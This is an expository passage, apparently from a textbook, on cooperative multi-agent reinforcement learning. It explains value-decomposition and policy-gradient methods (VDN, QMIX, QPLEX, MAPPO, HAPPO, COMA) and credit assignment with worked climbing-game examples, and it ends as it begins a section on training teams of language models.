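Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use the simplest combination:

Q_tot(h, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

A sum is highest when every term is highest, so IGM always holds. The training loop is ordinary deep Q-learning with a sum in it:

1. Each agent takes the action with its highest individual value or, with probability ε, a random action.
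2. The algorithm stores the observations, the joint action and the team reward r.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps and gives each the target y = r + γ Σᵢ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′; θ⁻), where θ⁻ is an older copy of the networks' parameters.
4. It adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce (y − Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ))².
5. At intervals it copies the current parameters into θ⁻.

No agent needs a reward of its own. When the reward is learned, the reward model outputs r, so stored rewards go out of date if the designers refit the model.

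Suppose two cooks' chosen actions have individual values of 2 and 3, and the target for their sum is 7. The sum is 2 too low, so if the values are stored in a table and the learning rate is 0.1, one update raises them to 2.2 and 3.2. Both cooks get equal credit from that update. Over many updates, the credit begins to differ because each action is paired with different actions by the partner. The individual values are still not returns, since adding 5 to all of one cook's values and subtracting 5 from all of the other's leaves every sum and each cook's ranking of actions unchanged.

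Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to prevent what they call the lazy agent problem. When they trained a single controller for two agents, it sometimes learned to use only one, because the second agent's exploration disrupted what the first had learned. In their two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than a single controller or independent learners.

VDN is an approximation even when the reward is a sum of one term per agent. With two agents, the team's true value is then a sum of two parts, but each part can depend on both agents because one agent's move may change what the other can do later.

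### The additive fit in the climbing game

In a one-step game, the target is the payoff. If the data contain all nine joint actions equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error gives each cell its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For row 3 and column 3, that is 1.67 + 3.67 − (−3.44) = 8.78.

| Fitted value (true payoff) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
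| Row 1 | −9.22 (11) | −10.56 (−30) | 0.78 (0) |
| Row 2 | −8.56 (−30) | −9.89 (7) | 1.44 (6) |
| Row 3 | −1.22 (0) | −2.56 (0) | 8.78 (5) |

The agents choose row 3 and column 3 and receive 5. The cell worth 11 gets a fitted value of −9.22 because its row and column each contain a −30. Albrecht and colleagues trained VDN on this game with random play and obtained nearly the same values, 8.59 for the chosen cell and −8.84 for the cell worth 11.

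More training would not help, because this is already the best possible sum, but different data would change it. Whenever the agents' recorded actions are independent of each other, the best sum ranks an agent's actions by their average payoff against the partner's recorded play. Suppose the agents start at the cell worth 5 and VDN learns only from recent games. If each agent acts at random 15% of the time, they stay there. At 10% they move to the cell worth 6, and at 5% they follow the best-response path to 7, but none of these rates gets them to 11.

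### QMIX allows any increasing combination

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network f:

Q_tot(h, a, s) = f( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ); s ), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Raising an individual value can never lower the team value, so each agent can still maximise its own value. (If some slope is zero, there may be ties, so Albrecht and colleagues require every slope to be positive.) The mixing network gets its weights from other networks, called hypernetworks, which take the full state as input. An absolute-value function keeps those weights non-negative. The state can still affect the team value in any way, because it enters through the hypernetworks rather than as an input to f. The training loop is the same as VDN's, with f in place of both sums, and f is discarded after training.

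Rashid and colleagues show the benefit of this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between a state where every joint action gives a reward of 7 and one where the joint actions give 0, 1, 1 and 8. In the second state, VDN learned to pick the best joint action but valued it at only 6.51. It therefore chose the first state and received 7, whereas QMIX valued both states correctly and received 8. So an additive fit can reduce the reward even when it ranks the actions in a state correctly, because earlier decisions depend on the size of the value.

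QMIX cannot represent a team value in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what the others do at the same moment. This happens in the climbing game, where row 1 is agent 1's best reply to column 1 and its worst reply to column 2. With uniform data, the monotonic table with the smallest squared error gives 5 to row 3 with column 3 and only 4.25 to the cell worth 11, so the agents again choose the cell worth 5. The QMIX team that Albrecht and colleagues trained received 6, although its network fitted the payoffs less closely than this table does.

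### Three ways to represent more

QTRAN keeps the sum for choosing actions but also trains an unrestricted network Q_joint to estimate the true team value. A third network supplies a correction V that depends on the histories and not on the actions. Son and colleagues require

Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + V(h) − Q_joint(h, a) = 0 at the joint action the agents prefer, and ≥ 0 at every other

The sum must therefore be exact at the preferred joint action but may overestimate the values of the others. In the climbing game, this holds if each agent's first action has value 0, its other two have value −2, and V = 11. The sum plus V is then 11 in the best cell, 7 or 9 elsewhere, and never below the true payoff. QTRAN adds one loss for the equality and one for the inequality to the usual Q-learning loss for Q_joint.

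When Albrecht and colleagues trained QTRAN on this game, it found 11. In large tasks, though, Q_joint is hard to learn, and the losses encourage the two requirements but don't guarantee them. Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy StarCraft battles. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

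*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the monotonic network but changes the loss, giving full weight to errors on joint actions that may be optimal and a smaller weight α to errors on the others. The idealised central version gives full weight only to the best joint action, while the optimistic version gives it to every joint action whose value the network currently underestimates. To identify these actions, the algorithm must learn a second, unrestricted team value, so it needs much the same extra learning as QTRAN.

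QPLEX, from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, splits each individual value into Vᵢ, the value of the agent's best action, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is zero for that action and negative for worse ones:

Q_tot = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0

The weights λᵢ may depend on the whole joint action, but because they are positive, they cannot make another joint action better than the one the agents prefer. Suppose V₁ + V₂ = 11 and each agent's second and third actions have an advantage of −1. In row 1 with column 2, a weight of 41 gives 11 − 41 = −30. In row 2 with column 2, two weights of 2 give 11 − 4 = 7. QPLEX can represent any table this way while satisfying IGM exactly, but its attention network has to learn suitable weights for the joint actions.

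### Why representation is not enough

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine where value-factorization methods stop. They call a joint action a stable point if the agents still prefer it after the algorithm refits the values around it. Earlier proofs mostly started from agents that already preferred the optimal joint action. If the agents start with a different preference, QPLEX can stop at a worse joint action.

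In the climbing game, for example, suppose the agents currently prefer row 2 and column 2, which is worth 7. QPLEX cannot assign any other cell a higher value, so its best fit to uniform data gives 9 to both this cell and the cell worth 11. It can raise the value of the cell worth 11 to 9 by shrinking the weights λᵢ there almost to zero. But with weights near zero, the high payoff no longer affects the agents' individual values, and they keep choosing the cell worth 7.

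Weighted QMIX can fail even from the right starting point. Rashid and colleagues proved that for a small enough α the weighted fit has the correct best joint action. Tao and colleagues nevertheless found a table where weighted QMIX cannot stay at the optimum for any α. The climbing game is another such table under central weighting. Consider this monotonic fit:

| Fitted value | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
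|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −17.7 | 11 |
| Row 2 | −17.7 | −17.7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

This fit is exact for the best cell, and its squared errors elsewhere add up to 1,191. The closest fit in which the agents prefer row 1 and column 1 has errors of 1,460. Both totals are multiplied by α, so the first fit has the lower weighted error whatever α is. In its table, the cell worth 11 ties for the highest team value, but row 3 is never worse than row 1 and is better in column 2. Agent 1 therefore prefers row 3, agent 2 prefers column 3 for the same reason, and they receive 5.

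To fix this, Tao and colleagues fit the team value in rounds. After each round, the algorithm replaces every payoff with its gain over the payoff of the last chosen joint action, or with zero if there is no gain. If the first round ends at 5, the entries 11, 7 and 6 become 6, 2 and 1, and the rest become 0. Even a plain sum then favours row 1 and column 1. The method outperformed competing methods in predator–prey games and StarCraft. But setting losses to zero also hides the −30, which matters if the agents sometimes take the wrong action.

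*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and drops QMIX's monotonicity restriction on the mixing network. This fails with uniformly random data, because the network can fit every payoff exactly while the agents' individual values favor the wrong actions. When the agents collected data by mostly following their current values, the method reliably found the optimum in matrix games and beat monotonic methods on harder benchmarks.

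Hu and colleagues' proof that wrong solutions with zero loss are unstable can't be right as it stands. Their loss is an average of squared errors and never falls below zero, so a solution with zero loss is at a minimum and cannot be the saddle point they describe. Their experiments still support the method, but don't explain when it will work. We have even less reason to expect success on a fixed dataset, because the agents' changing preferences cannot affect which joint actions the network learns from. Wang and colleagues reported good results for QPLEX on recorded StarCraft games, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody had systematically studied non-linear mixing on recordings before their own work.

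### Additive reward models

A reward model that sums a separate term for each agent has the same limit as VDN, because it can't express that two actions are good only together. Suppose the designers fit r̂(a) = r̂₁(a₁) + r̂₂(a₂) to comparisons of joint actions in the climbing game. This model can't reproduce the payoffs or even match the labels. A judge prefers column 1 to column 2 in row 1 and the reverse in row 2, but the model ranks the columns the same way in every row.

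If the judge compares every pair of cells equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the highest scores to the row and the column whose cells win the most comparisons. These are row 2 and column 3, so a team that optimises this reward perfectly receives 6. This differs from the least-squares result because a loss by 41 points counts as one lost comparison, much like a loss by 1 point.

A reward model that takes the joint action as input has no such limit, but it needs more data. For five cooks with six actions each, an additive table has 30 entries per state and a joint table has 7,776. A neural network can generalise between joint actions, but its training data contains no evidence about a combination unlike any a judge has seen. To learn whether two actions are good only together, designers need labels for both actions together, for each one without the other, and for neither.

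As an intermediate choice, the reward model can include a term for each pair of agents, which takes 10 × 36 = 360 entries for the five cooks. Albrecht and colleagues describe coordination graphs, which apply the same idea to values. Pairwise values make acting harder because the agents must work out their best joint action together, but pairwise rewards avoid this problem because the agents need the reward model only during training.

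However, a better reward model does not remove the learner's own limit. VDN trained on the exact payoffs of the climbing game with uniform data still ends at a payoff of 5.

### Where the method works

The restriction does less harm in most cooperative tasks than in the climbing game, because it applies only to choices that agents make at the same step. If one cook puts down an onion and the other picks it up later, the second cook can see the onion, and its individual value can account for it. Tao and colleagues describe SMAC as nearly monotonic, which helps explain why QMIX did well there. In the 2020 experiments of Rashid and colleagues, QMIX had the highest average win rate over 14 battles. The default reward in those battles also includes points for damage and kills along the way.

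Rare rewards are a separate difficulty. Albrecht and colleagues found that QMIX clearly beat VDN and independent Q-learning in a small foraging task. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison across 21 tasks with a shared reward, including foraging, warehouse work and pushing boulders. Many of these tasks give a reward only when several agents succeed together, which random exploration seldom achieves.

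Schäfer and colleagues gave each agent several value networks instead of one. During training, an agent prefers actions that have a high average value or on which its networks disagree. Disagreement is a useful signal because an action that needs a partner's help succeeds only some of the time. Averaging the networks also gives steadier training targets, and after training the agent chooses each action by a vote among its networks. Over the 21 tasks, this raised final returns by 47% for VDN, 60% for independent Q-learning and 538% for QMIX. The large gain for QMIX suggests that the plain version had learned very little in many of these tasks, and that a more flexible mixing network does not replace exploration.

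VDN and QMIX are therefore a good first choice for a team with one shared reward, a modest number of discrete actions per agent and frequent rewards, especially when new games are hard to obtain, since both can reuse stored ones. They are poorly suited to tasks where a mismatch between the agents' actions in a single step greatly lowers the reward, as when two robots must lift a heavy object at the same moment. Designers can check for this problem after training by comparing Q_tot for the chosen joint actions with the learned return that follows. In the climbing game, VDN predicts 8.78 but the team gets 5. A persistent gap can have other causes, such as Q-learning's tendency to overestimate, but it is a good reason to try a richer decomposition or another kind of algorithm.

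## Training with policy gradients and dividing credit

Value decomposition restricts the form of the team value so that the agents can act separately. Policy gradient methods do not require this restriction, because each agent has its own policy and uses the critic only during training. Their main difficulty is credit assignment, because each agent updates its policy using a return that also depends on its teammates' actions.

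### The gradient for one agent

If hᵢ is agent i's history and a₋ᵢ are its teammates' actions, the policy gradient for agent i is

∇ᵢJ = E[ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own parameters. The expectation averages over everything the teammates might do, but each sample contains only one choice by each of them. Suppose agent 2 picks columns uniformly in the climbing game. Row 1 is worth −6.33 on average, but a single round gives 11, −30 or 0, with a standard deviation of 17.3. If the round happens to give 11, the update makes row 1 more probable, although on average it should become less so.

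A critic can remove this noise by averaging over the teammates' actions in advance, so that row 1 always has the value −6.33. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared this with a critic that values the whole joint action. If both critics are exact, the joint one gives agent i's gradient a higher variance, by at most

(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

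Here ε is the largest advantage any one agent's action can have when the others' actions are fixed, and B is the largest size of ∇ᵢ log πᵢ. This upper bound is proportional to the number of teammates.

Large teams also learn slowly when rewards are rare. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) analyses a game where N agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 only if all of them choose the first. If they start by choosing at random, the gradient from a single round points in the right direction with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is 1/32 for five agents and 1/1,024 for ten. In every other round the reward is zero, so the plain policy gradient leaves the agents' policies unchanged rather than pushing them in the wrong direction.

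### What the critic receives

The best-known algorithms differ mainly in their critics.

| Algorithm | Critic's input | Games used for training | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO (IPPO) | The agent's own history | Recent | Discrete or continuous |
| MAPPO | The full state | Recent | Discrete or continuous |
| MADDPG | All observations and all actions | Recent and stored | Continuous |

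IPPO runs a separate copy of PPO for each agent, so training needs no central information. Each agent's critic averages over whatever the agent cannot observe, including its teammates' policies, and the critic's estimates go out of date when those policies change. Independent learning can still work well. Albrecht and colleagues trained independent actor-critic agents, a simpler relative of IPPO, on a foraging task with about five billion states. Two agents learned to collect nearly all the items within 40 million steps, which took about three hours on an ordinary processor. In a larger version, three agents collected about half of the items.

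MAPPO's critic can distinguish good positions from bad ones even when the agent's own observations are not enough to do so. This helps in the speaker–listener task, where only the speaker observes which of three landmarks is the target. A critic that receives only the listener's observations cannot identify the target. Albrecht and colleagues found that an actor-critic method with a central critic reached higher returns in this task than the independent version. They also advise giving a central critic the agent's own history, because the policy may depend on earlier observations and the critic's value estimates would otherwise be inaccurate.

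MAPPO still gives every agent the same advantage for a joint action. If one cook serves a soup while the other walks into a wall, the algorithm reinforces both actions.

MADDPG, the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues introduced, is for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Agent i's policy μᵢ outputs a single action for each observation oᵢ, and the critic takes x, which contains all the observations, together with all the actions. The gradient follows the slope of the critic's output:

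∇ᵢJ = E[ ∇ᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Q(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The next state depends only on the current state and the joint action, so when the critic receives every agent's action, a change in a teammate's policy no longer looks like a change in the environment. The critic can therefore learn from stored steps. Lowe and colleagues train one critic per agent so that agents can have different rewards, while *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses one shared critic for a team with a single reward.

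In the speaker–listener task, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of games with MADDPG and 32.0% with the same method using separate critics. MADDPG helped much less when six agents had to cover six landmarks. Their average distance from a landmark was 3.345 with MADDPG and 3.350 with separate critics, although MADDPG reduced collisions from 1.585 to 1.366 per game.

Lowe and colleagues argue that giving the critic all the agents' actions reduces uncertainty, while Kuba, Wen and colleagues show that it adds variance. These claims apply to different stages of training. In the climbing game, a critic given both the row and the column can learn the payoffs exactly, whereas one given only the row must average noisy rewards, and the correct average changes whenever agent 2's policy does. But once both critics are accurate, the joint critic's output varies with agent 2's random choice of column,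 which adds variance to agent 1's gradient.

Stored steps also bias MADDPG's policies, because the update for agent i uses its teammates' stored actions. *3DPG* (2022) finds that the policies partly adapt to how teammates used to behave, including their random exploration. In the climbing game, if agent 2 had switched to column 1 but most stored rounds used columns 2 and 3, agent 1 would keep avoiding row 1. IPPO and MAPPO avoid the problem by using only recent games, but they need more games.

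Many implementations also train one policy network for all agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can severely reduce the team's reward when agents need different roles. In the paper's example game, an even number n of agents earn 1 only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. If every agent has the same policy, the team can earn at most 2/2ⁿ on average, which is 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten. Adding the agent's number to the network's input can be enough to fix this. The other option in Robohub's *Why do Policy Gradient Methods work so well in Cooperative MARL?* (2022) is to give each agent its own network.

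### Updating one agent at a time

Simultaneous updates can lower the shared reward even when each agent has its own network. Kuba, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each output a random number and receive the product as their shared reward. The numbers have means of −0.25 and 0.25 and a variance of 1, so the average reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 would gain by raising its mean and agent 2 by lowering its own. The example limits policy changes so that each mean can move by up to 1. If both agents move by 1 at the same time, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the average reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 then responds to the new policy, the means become 0.75 and 1.25, and the average reward rises to 0.94.

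The researchers turn this into a general method with an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The term Aₘ is the change in expected return when agent m takes its action, given that agents 1 to m − 1 have taken theirs and the remaining agents follow their current policies. When these changes are summed, everything cancels except the expected return of the full joint action and the value of the state. The identity therefore holds for any order of agents and any shared reward, without the restrictions that VDN or QMIX impose.

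In each round of the exact procedure:

1. The algorithm computes the advantages of all joint actions under the current joint policy and puts the agents in a random order.
2. The first agent chooses the policy that maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy.
3. Each later agent does the same, but its expected advantage takes into account the new policies of the agents before it.

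The guarantee comes from the inequality

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σₘ [ Lₘ − C · KLₘ ]

where Lₘ is agent m's expected advantage, KLₘ is the largest divergence between its new and old policies in any state, and C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)². An agent can always make its bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so the best choice never makes the bracket negative and the return never falls. If every order has a fixed positive probability, any joint policy on which the procedure settles is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, agents that see the full state, and policies that give every action at least a small probability.

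The return can still get stuck below the optimum. In a one-step game, γ is 0, so C is also 0 and the procedure reduces to agents taking turns choosing best responses. In the climbing game, this can stop at a return of 7, although the optimum is 11. The identity splits the total advantage of 4 for moving from 7 to 11 into −37 for the agent that switches first and +41 for the agent that follows. Neither agent will switch first, because that step alone lowers the return.

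If the reward comes from a model, the guarantee covers only the learned return, as with alternating best responses. Suppose the model is correct except that it gives 8 instead of 6 to row 2 with column 3. When the agents are at the entry with return 7, agent 2 moves to column 3. The learned return rises from 7 to 8, consistent with the theorem, but the true return falls from 7 to 6. The guarantee also requires the reward to stay fixed, so the return may fall when the designers refit the model.

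The exact procedure is impractical for large problems. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty would allow only minute changes. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence and searches for a step that respects it. HAPPO, the PPO version, is simpler. Agent m maximises the average of

min( ρₘM, clip(ρₘ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · M ), with M = ρ₁ · … · ρₘ₋₁ · A(s, a)

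where ρⱼ is the probability of agent j's action under its new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The product reweights the old games so that they count as if the earlier agents had already used their new policies. Neither practical version keeps the strict guarantee.

The weights can vary a great deal in a large team. With ten agents and ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, the product for the last agent can range from 0.13 to 5.2, so one step may count almost 40 times as much as another. *Efficient Multi-Agent Cooperation Learning through Teammate Lookahead* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the resulting variance as a weakness of HAPPO, although its benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of this variance.

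HAPPO's best results are on simulated robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents. Kuba, Chen and colleagues found that HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG in these tasks, and that HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. Chen and colleagues also found that HAPPO outscored MAPPO in all six of their robot tasks, by 2,471 to 1,034 in one of them. There is much less reason to prefer HAPPO in StarCraft, where all the methods that Kuba, Chen and colleagues compared won every battle. In the later experiments, MAPPO had a slightly higher win rate than HAPPO on two of three StarCraft maps.

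### Predicting the teammates' next policies

HAPPO lets agents that update later respond to those that update earlier, but the earlier ones still learn from games with their teammates' old policies. Chen and colleagues call this problem teammate delay. In their example, one agent buys ingredients and another cooks. The buyer learns to buy for hamburgers, but in the same update the cook switches to vegetable salad.

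They address this by predicting how the teammates' policies will change. The algorithm learns a model of the environment from stored steps and runs one round of policy updates inside it. The agents then play real games with the predicted policies. The algorithm corrects the value estimates for the difference between the predicted and actual policies, then uses the games to update the actual ones. The researchers prove a bound on how far the updated team falls short of the optimum. The bound includes a term that grows with the distance between the policies that played the games and the updated policies, and a good prediction makes this term smaller.

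They added this lookahead to HAPPO and tested it with known rewards. The lookahead improved the average score in nine of twelve tasks. In one robot task the score rose from 2,471 to 3,393, and in a football exercise that starts from a corner kick the success rate rose from 49% to 63%. It did worse in both tasks where a two-legged robot had to walk, perhaps because balance is hard to predict.

When the reward is learned, the reward model already supplies the rewards, so an environment model only needs to predict the next states. But an inaccurate prediction may describe a state unlike any the judges saw, and the reward model's output for that state would be unreliable.

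### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

None of these methods separates an agent's contribution from its teammates'. Difference rewards do this by asking how the team reward would change if one agent had done something else:

dᵢ = r(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − r(s, cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where cᵢ is a default action for agent i. Suppose the team is at row 2 and column 2 of the climbing game, with a payoff of 7, and the default is each agent's third action. The row agent's difference reward is 7 − 0 = 7, and the column agent's is 7 − 6 = 1. The two do not add up to the team's payoff, and they depend heavily on the default. If the default were the first action, both agents would get 7 − (−30) = 37.

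The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's actual action, so it cannot change which action is best given what the teammates do. The equilibrium at 7 therefore remains an equilibrium under difference rewards. Difference rewards can speed up learning by removing the part of the reward that the agent did not affect.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradient, or COMA, avoids choosing a default. It compares the action with what the agent would have achieved on average by following its current policy while its teammates' actions stayed the same:

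Advᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all of agent i's actions a′ᵢ. Suppose each agent in the climbing game plays its second action 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. When both play their second action, the row agent's baseline is 0.05 × (−30) + 0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.8, so its advantage is 2.2. The column agent's baseline is 5.1, so its advantage is 1.9. COMA uses Q instead of the immediate reward, so a cook can also get credit for an onion that becomes soup much later.

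The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because an agent's action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, even when all are multiplied by the same number. It also removes the number of agents from the variance bound of Kuba, Wen and colleagues, leaving (εᵢBᵢ)² / (1 − γ²), where εᵢ and Bᵢ are the limits for agent i alone. If the payoff is a sum of separate contributions, the baseline removes the teammates' part completely. But in the climbing game with uniform play, it reduces the standard deviation of the signal for row 1 only from 17.3 to 16.2, because almost all the variation comes from how the two actions combine.

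COMA often trains unstably. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to high variance in the baseline and inconsistent value estimates. Kuba, Wen and colleagues derive a baseline with the lowest possible variance, which gives more weight to actions whose probabilities have large gradients. In their example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. Replacing COMA's baseline of 11.7 with theirs, about 43.7, reduces the variance of the gradient from 1,015 to 673. When they added the new baseline to multi-agent PPO, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only about 9% for a simulated robot controlled by six agents.

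A learned reward makes difference rewards easier to compute but less trustworthy. Albrecht and colleagues note that computing them requires access to the reward function, which an environment may not provide. With a reward model, designers can evaluate any joint action. The calculation also avoids the ambiguity of per-agent rewards because it uses only differences between outputs of one team model.

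However, the calculation queries joint actions that the judges may never have seen. For the joint action with payoff 7, difference rewards with the third action as the default need the values of row 3 with column 2 and row 2 with column 3. COMA's baseline needs every cell in row 2 and column 2. Unilateral coverage requires this same set of cells, and the set changes whenever the joint policy does.

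Suppose the judges compared only the cells worth 11, 7 and 5, and the reward model gives 9 to row 2 with column 3. The column agent's difference reward is then 7 − 9 = −2 instead of 7 − 6 = 1, even though the model gives the correct reward for the joint action the agents played. With an ordinary policy gradient, this error has no effect until the agents play that cell, and a judge could then see the recording. With a counterfactual calculation, the error can affect training even if the agents never play that cell. Designers who use counterfactual calculations should therefore have judges compare some games in which a single agent deviates from the current joint policy.

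### Hidden gifts

Credit is hard to assign when an agent helps a teammate and neither can see how the help led to the reward. Malenfant and Richards (2025) built a small task to study this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move about a grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 if both doors are opened within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it for the other. It loses no reward by doing so, but an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. Because agents are also rewarded for opening their own doors, the task is not strictly a Dec-POMDP.

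The researchers tested nine algorithms, including IPPO, MAPPO, COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and a plain policy gradient. They trained each one ten times, with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the task. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN stopped dropping the key. MAPPO learned to open individual doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards. COMA's agents sometimes dropped the key, but the counterfactual baseline made the training loss excessively negative, and they did not learn to open both doors. Agents that stop contributing are also a problem in teams of language models.

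Letting the agents observe whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Letting them observe their own last action helped only those trained with the plain policy gradient, which then did much better than random. MAPPO, COMA and QMIX still failed. Observing the last action probably helped because an agent with a memory could then connect the later reward with having dropped the key. It is unclear why PPO's clipping would prevent this.

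The plain policy gradient still gave very different results from run to run. Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction for the way the collective reward depends on a partner that is also learning. Their simplest version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy and adds the term

∇ᵢĴ_c / E[ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) ]

where Ĵ_c is the expected collective reward weighted by the log-probability of the agent's action. With 26,000 episodes, self-correction had the lowest variance of the versions they tested. In the later version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards also compared it with LOLA, which takes the partner's next update into account. LOLA reached a similar median success rate by the end, but its results varied more.

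The experiments support the correction better than its derivation does. The derivation takes the gradient of the collective reward with respect to an agent's parameters, but the reward for opening both doors is a fixed number that does not depend on those parameters. The method also requires designers to separate the collective reward from the individual rewards, and a reward model fitted to whole-team comparisons does not separate them.

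### Separate rewards for a known team goal

Giving agents different rewards can help even when they share a goal. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014), the true team reward is known and is used to evaluate the team, but each agent plans with its own reward. That reward is the team reward plus a learned coefficient times a bonus for visiting places the agent has not been to recently. A gradient method adjusts each coefficient to increase the true team return.

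In one of the two tasks, a pair of agents had to collect food that appeared in changing places and repair a shelter that broke with probability 0.3 at each step. One agent usually learned a slightly positive coefficient, which made it explore and find food. The other learned a slightly negative one, which kept it near the shelter. Teams with a separate learned reward for each agent did best, followed by teams with one learned reward for both. Teams that planned with the true reward did worst, even when they were allowed extra planning time equal to the time the others spent learning rewards.

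In the other task, two agents had to trap a prey in a corner and did not need different roles. A single learned reward worked best there, and separate rewards came second, ahead of the true reward. The benefit depends on the agents' limitations. When the agents in the food task could plan far enough ahead, those using the true reward specialised just as well.

Designers could apply the same idea to a reward model by using it to score the team while other rewards guide the individual agents. But the method would then adjust the guiding rewards to increase the return computed from the reward model, so the method would also get better at exploiting that model's errors.

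### Choosing between policy gradients and value decomposition

Policy gradients have a modest advantage in recent benchmarks. In 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, MAPPO won 91.9%, 88.2% and 89.1% of battles on three StarCraft maps, while QMIX won 88.3%, 75.8% and 87.5%. Only the gap on the second map is clearly larger than the standard errors. All these runs used known rewards, so they do not show which family works better when a reward model makes errors. In the hidden-gifts experiments, plain policy-gradient agents with a memory of their own actions did better than MAPPO and QMIX, which both failed.

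Policy gradients also have an advantage when several joint actions are equally good. Robohub gives the example of a game where two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Separate policies can settle on either solution, but no value decomposition that satisfies IGM can represent these payoffs. A decomposed value can still lead the agents to one of the solutions, so the example is weaker evidence for policy gradients than it seems. In the climbing game, neither policy gradients nor value decomposition reaches the optimum in its standard form.

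The choice of method therefore depends mostly on the type of actions and how easily new games can be produced. MAPPO is a sensible default when a simulator can produce new games easily, and policy gradients are the natural choice for continuous actions. HAPPO is worth trying when the agents have different bodies or jobs. VDN and QMIX are still better when new games are scarce. New games also help when the reward is learned, because judges can compare the team's latest behaviour instead of relying on recordings of earlier versions of the team.

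## Training teams of language models

Policy gradients can also train a team of language models, such as one model that writes a helper function and another that writes the program calling it. In Dec-POMDP terms, an agent's actions are the text it writes, including messages to teammates, and its observations are its instructions and any part of the conversation it can see. The team often receives a reward only when it submits its final answer.

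Designers can treat either a token or a complete reply as one action. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that tokens give a smaller set of actions but a very long game, while complete replies give a short game with an enormous set of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 300 tokens. VDN and QMIX require each agent to compare the values of all its possible actions, which is impossible with this many replies. Liu, Liang and colleagues add that centralised critics also scale poorly to such large action spaces. The methods below therefore all use policy gradients, and most replace the critic with comparisons between several attempts, as GRPO does.

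The reward for such a team may be specified, such as an answer check or a set of unit tests, or learned, such as the output of a trained verifier. Most of the experiments below used specified rewards. They show how to train the team but give little evidence about what happens when the reward is wrong.

### Four agents and four numbers

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives a small example that takes about five hours on two H200 graphics processors and costs roughly $50. Four copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, each receive a private whole number from 1 to 99. They can send each other messages, and the team succeeds if any copy submits all four numbers in ascending order. The reward is specified rather than learned, because a program can check the list and count the tokens.

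The task comes from Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, who gave the agents no roles and no turn order. Each agent can call one tool to message a single teammate or the whole team, and another to read its unread messages. The team's reward is

R = S · ( 1 − 0.25 · tokens used / tokens allowed )

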